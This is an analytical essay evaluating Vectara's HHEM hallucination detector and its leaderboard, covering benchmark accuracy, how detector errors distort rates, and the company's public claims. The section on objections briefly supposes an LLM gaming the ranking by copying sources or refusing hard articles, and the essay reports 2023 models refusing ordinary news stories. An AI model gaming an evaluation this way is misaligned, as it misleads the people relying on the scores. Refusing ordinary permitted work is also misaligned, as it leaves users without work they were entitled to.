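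For the *HalluMix* benchmark, Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) made hallucinated summaries by pairing real summaries with unrelated documents, so almost everything in them was unsupported. HHEM-2.1-Open was right 92.6% of the time on summaries of scientific papers and 91.5% on summaries of government reports, which were among the longest texts in the test. On questions from DROP, where the false answer was a plausible name, date or number from the same passage, it was right 47.8% of the time. So HHEM can handle long texts when the mismatch is obvious, but it can still fail on short answers when the error is subtle. Its overall accuracy was 74.9%, sixth out of seven detectors. The top detector, with 82.1%, was a product of Quotient AI, where Emery and colleagues work.

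Zhang and colleagues tried to improve HHEM's detection by splitting each summary into segments, retrieving the relevant part of the source for each one, and flagging the summary if any segment scored low. Recall rose from 32.2% to 54.4% and accuracy from 55.8% to 61.7%, but the share of sound summaries that HHEM passed fell from 79.4% to 69.0%. The extra processing took about eight hours, compared with ten minutes for HHEM alone.

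Checking a summary claim by claim can be expected to produce more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 3% of supported claims and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes all ten claims in a faithful summary is 0.97^10, or about 74%, so it would wrongly flag about one such summary in four. A user who checks this way probably needs a threshold lower than 0.5.

HaluEval is also an imperfect guide to real errors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66% to 69% on benchmarks of hallucinations that LLMs produced naturally. Hallucinations written deliberately for a benchmark evidently have patterns that a model can learn. HHEM may not have learned them, but its 67.2% on HaluEval's answers is weak evidence of how often it would catch a chatbot's real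 mistakes.

### Tests in other fields

Vectara tested HHEM mainly on news, dialogue and general web questions. Outsiders have tried it on finance, medicine and arithmetic, with worse results.

In March 2025, *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* compared HHEM-2.1 with four other detectors on six datasets, including financial filings and medical research. HHEM was not among the leading detectors on any of them. The author, Ashish Sardana, lists a university affiliation, but the code is in a repository belonging to the company Cleanlab, whose own detector did best overall. The study also measured whether each answer was correct rather than whether its claims were supported, and some of the questions need calculation, which HHEM was not built to do.

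*From Detection to Diagnosis* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) found a similar weakness using labels closer to HHEM's purpose. It tested the open model on seven datasets and reported macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and consistent texts. On RAGTruth, HHEM scored 73.7, the highest of all the detectors and LLMs tested, with OpenAI's o4-mini at 71.9. Averaged over all seven datasets, HHEM came last with 57.6, while o4-mini scored 82.6. On FinanceBench, an evenly split dataset of questions about company filings, HHEM's accuracy was 50.6%, about what random guessing would achieve.

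HHEM most likely did well on RAGTruth and poorly on the other datasets because Vectara trained it on RAGTruth. Liu and colleagues were presenting a rival detector, but that doesn't explain the difference between datasets. If Vectara did train HHEM on RAGTruth, its published RAGTruth scores are a poor guide to how it will do on a company's own documents, particularly if they are full of figures.

Outsiders have tested the commercial model less often. In 2026, Yu and colleagues tested Vectara's paid service on RAGTruth examples, after finding that the benchmark's original labels had missed many hallucinations. In one subset of 408 examples, a second round of annotation had raised the number of passages marked as hallucinated from 86 to 865. Against these stricter labels, the commercial HHEM had a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.269, so everything it flagged was hallucinated, but it missed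 nearly three-quarters of the hallucinated responses. On a larger set that Yu and colleagues relabeled themselves, its precision was 0.894 and its recall 0.608.

HHEM had the best F1 of the existing detectors on both sets. Yu and colleagues' method, which uses an LLM to check each claim against the source, did better, with recalls of 0.718 and 0.920 but lower precision than HHEM on both. They used an LLM to choose which of the larger set's labels to review, which may have favored an LLM-based detector. The smaller set came from a separate relabeling effort, and HHEM's recall was lower there. Recall figures based on RAGTruth's original labels, including the 0.758 that Vectara reported for HHEM-2.3, are therefore probably too high.

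## The leaderboard, HHEM's adoption and Awadallah's public case

Vectara's leaderboard combines HHEM's scores for individual summaries into one hallucination rate for each LLM. Journalists and LLM developers have repeated these rates widely, so errors in HHEM affect people who have never run it.

### From scores to a hallucination rate

Every LLM gets the same documents and the same instruction to summarize each one using only the information in it. HHEM then scores each summary against its document. If 30 of an LLM's 1,000 summaries score below the threshold of 0.5, its hallucination rate is 3%. A summary with one invented date counts the same as one that is mostly invented.

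LLMs sometimes refuse to summarize a document. In 2023, some refused ordinary news stories that mentioned violence or a porn site. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports a separate answer rate. At launch, Vectara also computed every rate only on the 831 of 1,000 documents that all the LLMs had summarized, so an LLM couldn't improve its rate by refusing the hard ones.

The current leaderboard lacks this protection because Vectara now calculates each LLM's hallucination rate over only the articles it summarized. Vectara acknowledges that an LLM could lower its rate by refusing difficult articles, so it publishes answer rates and left LLMs that answered less than 95% of the time out of its chart of the top 25. An LLM could still decline 5% of the articles and stay in the chart, which matters when the best hallucination rates are around 3%.

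### Results from 2023 to 2025

In the first ranking, from November 1, 2023, GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.0%, and Google's PaLM-Chat had the highest, 27.2%. PaLM-Chat wrote 221 words on average, against 81 for GPT-4, which gave it more room for mistakes. It turned a one-sentence description of the Bollywood choreographer and director Veeru Devgan into a short biography that credited him with directing a film someone else directed. Google's PaLM model averaged only 36 words and still had a rate of 12.1%, so length was not the only cause.

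Vectara later rebuilt the leaderboard on a Hugging Face template so that it could evaluate new kinds of models, and by 2025 it covered more than 130 LLMs. In Vectara's ranking of April 29, 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash led with a hallucination rate of 0.7%, and the next nine LLMs were all between 0.8% and 1.3%. The test used about 1,000 documents, so 0.7% is about seven summaries. Chance could easily move a rate of 1% by 0.6 points in either direction, so the order of the top ten meant very little.

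The drop from 3.0% to 0.7% also overstates the progress LLMs had made, because Vectara had replaced HHEM-1.0-Open with a newer version in 2024. Several LLMs from the first ranking were still listed in April 2025, and their average summary lengths match the 2023 figures to a tenth of a word. Vectara almost certainly kept the old summaries and scored them again:

| LLM | Rate in November 2023 | Rate in April 2025 | Average words, both dates |
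|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% | 81.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.5% | 1.9% | 84.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% | 84.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% | 119.9 |
| Claude 2 | 8.5% | 17.4% | 87.5 |

Claude 2's rate doubled and GPT-4's fell by 40%, though apparently neither LLM had generated any new text. Small changes in which documents counted might explain some of the smaller shifts, but they could hardly explain a doubling.

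Vectara replaced the whole test in November 2025. *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, by Ahmed Awadallah and Ofer Mendelevitch, explained that LLMs had bunched together at the top of the old one. (The listed co-author is not Amr Awadallah, Vectara's co-founder.) The new test has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, whereas the old documents had a median length of about 217 words. About half of the articles are what Vectara calls high complexity, such as a manual page on how an electronic device selects its boot mode. The articles also cover law, medicine and finance. The new prompt forbids models from making inferences and limits each summary to 20% of the article's length.

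Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. As Vectara expected, rates were higher on long and complex articles. It attributed the general rise since the old leaderboard to the harder articles, which is probably mostly right. But the leaderboard now uses HHEM-2.3 to detect hallucinations, and a detector that misses fewer of them would raise the rates even if the articles had stayed the same.

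These standings are from November 2025, and most of the LLMs in them now have successors. Vectara has continued to update the leaderboard, most recently in May 2026 according to DEV.co's description of the project.

### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Several of the LLMs with high rates are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. SiliconANGLE (2025) had already reported in May 2025 that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for the company's earlier model, and that OpenAI's o1 had a rate of 2.4%, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4o.

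The DeepSeek gap is too large to be chance, but the OpenAI gap, about nine summaries in 1,000, could be. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at high effort, was a counterexample near the top of the same leaderboard, with a hallucination rate of 0.8%.

FaithJudge ranked the models differently. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates of 9.78% for a later version of R1 and 15.85% for GPT-4o. FaithJudge's rates are higher partly because its texts were chosen to be difficult, and the later R1 may be better than the first. Still, if reasoning itself made LLMs less faithful, R1 should do worse than GPT-4o on both tests.

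The November 2025 results are stronger evidence of a pattern because so many leading reasoning models did badly, possibly because they draw more inferences. The new prompt forbids these inferences, and HHEM may penalize them even when a reader would accept them. This explanation is speculative, and testing it would require reading the summaries.

### How HHEM's errors distort the rate

The measured hallucination rate combines the real hallucinations that HHEM catches with the consistent summaries that it wrongly flags:

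measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The true rate is the share of summaries that really contain a hallucination. The false-alarm rate is the share of consistent summaries that HHEM flags. As an illustration, which is not Vectara's own calculation, take HHEM-2.1-Open's results on RAGTruth summaries, a recall of 31.9% and a false-alarm rate of about 3.0%. An LLM that hallucinates in 1% of its summaries would get

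0.319 × 0.01 + 0.030 × 0.99 ≈ 0.033, or 3.3%

and an LLM that hallucinates in 20% of them would get

0.319 × 0.20 + 0.030 × 0.80 ≈ 0.088, or 8.8%.

The first LLM looks three times worse than it is, and the second looks less than half as bad as it is, so a twentyfold difference between them appears to be less than threefold.

The two LLMs are still in the right order. The order will always be right if HHEM's recall is higher than its false-alarm rate and both are the same for every LLM. But recall probably varies, because HHEM catches blatant additions more easily than a single wrong detail. Suppose one LLM hallucinates blatantly in 10% of its summaries and HHEM catches half of these. Another hallucinates subtly in 15%, and HHEM catches a quarter of these. With a false-alarm rate of 3% for both, the first LLM gets a measured hallucination rate of 7.7% and the second gets 6.3%, so the worse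 LLM ranks higher.

The RAGTruth figures do not apply exactly to the leaderboard. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, even a perfect LLM would have a measured hallucination rate of 3%, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash had 0.7% in April 2025. HHEM must therefore have raised very few false alarms on Gemini's summaries, but it could still have missed many hallucinations. If it caught 30% of them and raised no false alarms, Gemini's true hallucination rate was 2.3%. The current leaderboard uses a commercial version of HHEM that has higher recall in Vectara's tests. This should reduce the distortion, but nobody outside the company can measure the model's recall on the leaderboard's articles because they cannot see them.

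*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compares the older leaderboard's ranking of ten LLMs with a ranking based on FaithBench's human annotations. Of the 45 possible pairs of LLMs, the leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order from the human ranking, and FaithJudge put six in the opposite order. A random ranking would reverse 22 or 23 pairs on average.

The passages chosen for FaithBench put HHEM at a disadvantage, and FaithJudge had the help of annotated examples. Even so, a gap of a point or two on the leaderboard is weak evidence that one LLM hallucinates less than another.

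### Objections and Vectara's replies

The FAQ in the leaderboard's documentation answers several objections, including that an LLM could game the ranking by copying its source. Vectara replied that such an LLM would do badly at everything else its users wanted, and that Vectara does not recommend using the hallucination rate alone. This is a good answer for general-purpose LLMs, because their developers have little reason to ruin them for one ranking. But an LLM could still get a low rate by writing cautious summaries that stay close to the source's wording. The new limit of 20% prevents an LLM from copying a whole article, but not from copying a few sentences.

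Another objection is that one model is judging others. Vectara's defense depended on a high correlation with human raters, but the older leaderboard's ranking did not correlate that well with human ratings on FaithBench. Vectara's argument that human ratings go out of date has become stronger, since human raters would now have to read thousands of new summaries for each new LLM.

Critics also asked why Vectara did not test LLMs on well-known facts instead. Vectara replied that most LLMs recall such facts easily. This is a fair defense of testing summaries, but it means the leaderboard provides little information about errors on obscure facts, where Vectara thought most hallucinations occurred.

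The most serious problem now is that outsiders cannot reproduce the results. In 2023, anyone could download the documents, the summaries and the detector. HHEM-2.3 is available only as a paid service, and Vectara keeps the new articles private so that developers can't train their LLMs on them. Such contamination is a real problem for public benchmarks, but if Google disputed Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6%, nobody outside Vectara could settle the matter by reading the summaries. Vectara could reduce the problem by publishing a few hundred of the articles, with every LLM's summaries, and dropping those articles from later rankings.

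Vectara's publications are inconsistent about when outsiders lost the ability to reproduce the leaderboard's scores. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the open HHEM-2.1-Open was the judge for the leaderboard that preceded the November 2025 one. Vectara's August 2024 blog post names HHEM-2.1, which the leaderboard's documentation identifies as the commercial model, with HHEM-2.1-Open as a separate variant. The documentation is more likely to be right because it explicitly distinguishes the two models. If so, outsiders could read the summaries on that leaderboard but had been unable to rerun the exact judge since 2024.

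Vectara also ranked Mockingbird-2-Echo, an LLM that it had developed for RAG. It placed fourth in April 2025, with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. Vectara had chosen the documents, the prompt and the judge, and could have used HHEM while developing Mockingbird. An LLM tuned to score well on HHEM would learn to avoid the errors that HHEM catches, but not the ones it misses. Vectara states in its FAQ that none of the LLMs chosen had trained on HHEM's output, but does not address Mockingbird specifically. There is no evidence that Vectara tuned Mockingbird to HHEM, but the ranking would have been more convincing with an independent judge.

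### Downloads and other adoption

Vectara's *Celebrating 2 Million Downloads of HHEM*, from about October 2024, reports that half of the 2 million downloads had come in September. Vectara took this as a clear sign that businesses were moving RAG into important production systems. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* gives a total of over 3.5 million downloads in 2025.

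Download counts are weak evidence of how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts requests for files, so one company whose servers fetch the model every time they restart can account for thousands of downloads. Vectara had also put HHEM-2.1-Open on the old model's page in August 2024, so some of September's downloads may have come from existing software fetching the new files. The later total suggests that September was a spike. The 2025 paper discusses Llama 4, released that April, so the next 1.5 million downloads took about six months or more, an average of roughly 250,000 a month at most. The counts do show that the model reached far beyond Vectara's customers, but not how many of those users acted on its scores or whether the scores were right.

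Some of the best-known adopters used the leaderboard more than the model. Intel's *Vectara*, a testimonial page from when HHEM had about 120,000 downloads, promotes the leaderboard result of Intel's LLM, Neural-Chat-7B. A version of that LLM had a hallucination rate of 2.6% in April 2025, behind more than 30 others. The ranking gave Intel useful publicity, and a good result for a small, freely downloadable LLM supported Vectara's argument that faithful summaries did not require a proprietary LLM.

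The OECD lists HHEM in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, under robustness and transparency. The entry mixes up HHEM's versions, so it is better evidence that HHEM is well known than that anyone at the OECD tested it. HalluLens, from researchers at Meta, includes HHEM in its account of how to test whether LLMs stay faithful to a source.

Research use is easier to verify than production use. Independent groups regularly compare their new detectors with HHEM, often to show that theirs are better. HHEM suits these comparisons because it is free, small and simple to run. The leaderboard's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had 2,229 stars in April 2025 and about 3,300 in May 2026. A star is more like a bookmark than a sign of use, but the growth suggests that developers were still interested after the dataset became private.

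### Awadallah's public case

Amr Awadallah, Vectara's chief executive when it released HHEM, has used the leaderboard to argue that businesses should not trust LLMs on their own. In the New York Times story about the November 2023 launch, he called it "a fundamental problem" that LLMs still introduced errors when summarizing 10 to 20 facts they had just been given. The released summaries support this, since readers could see the errors in them. The exact rates in the story, from 3% to 27%, are less reliable because they came from HHEM-1.0-Open, which later did little better than guessing on RAGTruth summaries.

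By May 2025 he had gone further, telling the same newspaper that LLMs "will always hallucinate". According to a profile by CEOInterviews, a site that collects executives' public remarks, he has also called hallucination an inherent problem of LLMs and cited the leaderboard as support.

The leaderboard shows that HHEM flagged summaries by the LLMs Vectara tested. This is evidence about those LLMs on those texts, but it can't establish Awadallah's claim. The leaderboard couldn't confirm the end of hallucination either, because any detector that raises false alarms will sometimes give a perfect LLM a rate above zero. Vectara's definition doesn't make hallucination unavoidable, since a system that only copied its source would never hallucinate. Awadallah's claim needs a separate argument for why LLMs that write freely must sometimes add things.

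He has been more optimistic elsewhere. In an undated interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Amr Awadallah on AI development timeline*, he predicted "very very good solutions for the hallucination problem" within about a year and a half. The two positions are compatible if a good solution means catching or correcting most errors, which is what Vectara sells, rather than building an LLM that makes none. Eye On A.I.'s *#264 Amr Awadallah* (2025), a podcast episode from June, presents the company's mission as making AI "hallucination-free", which is more than a detector with imperfect recall can achieve.

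His other interviews in 2025 also covered Vectara's products. The Stack Overflow Podcast's *How do you fact-check an AI?* (2025) discusses Mockingbird as a way to minimize hallucinations. In an interview with Turing Post, he argued that RAG was far from obsolete and that systems companies build for themselves fail in production. A business that accepted these claims would have good reason to buy Vectara's platform, and if hallucination is permanent, there will always be a market for detecting it. His claims may still be correct, but they need support from people who don't share his commercial interest.

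He made a more testable claim in May 2025, when Vectara launched its Hallucination Corrector, which revises unsupported text. He told SiliconANGLE that LLMs "still fall distressingly short" of the accuracy that finance, health care and law require. The leaderboard at the time was poor evidence for this because it used mostly short news articles and the best LLMs had hallucination rates near 1%. The November 2025 version is more relevant because it includes legal, medical and financial texts, and many leading LLMs had rates above 10%. Settling the question would still require knowing how many of the flagged summaries contained errors that would matter to a lawyer or doctor, and what error rate those professions would accept.
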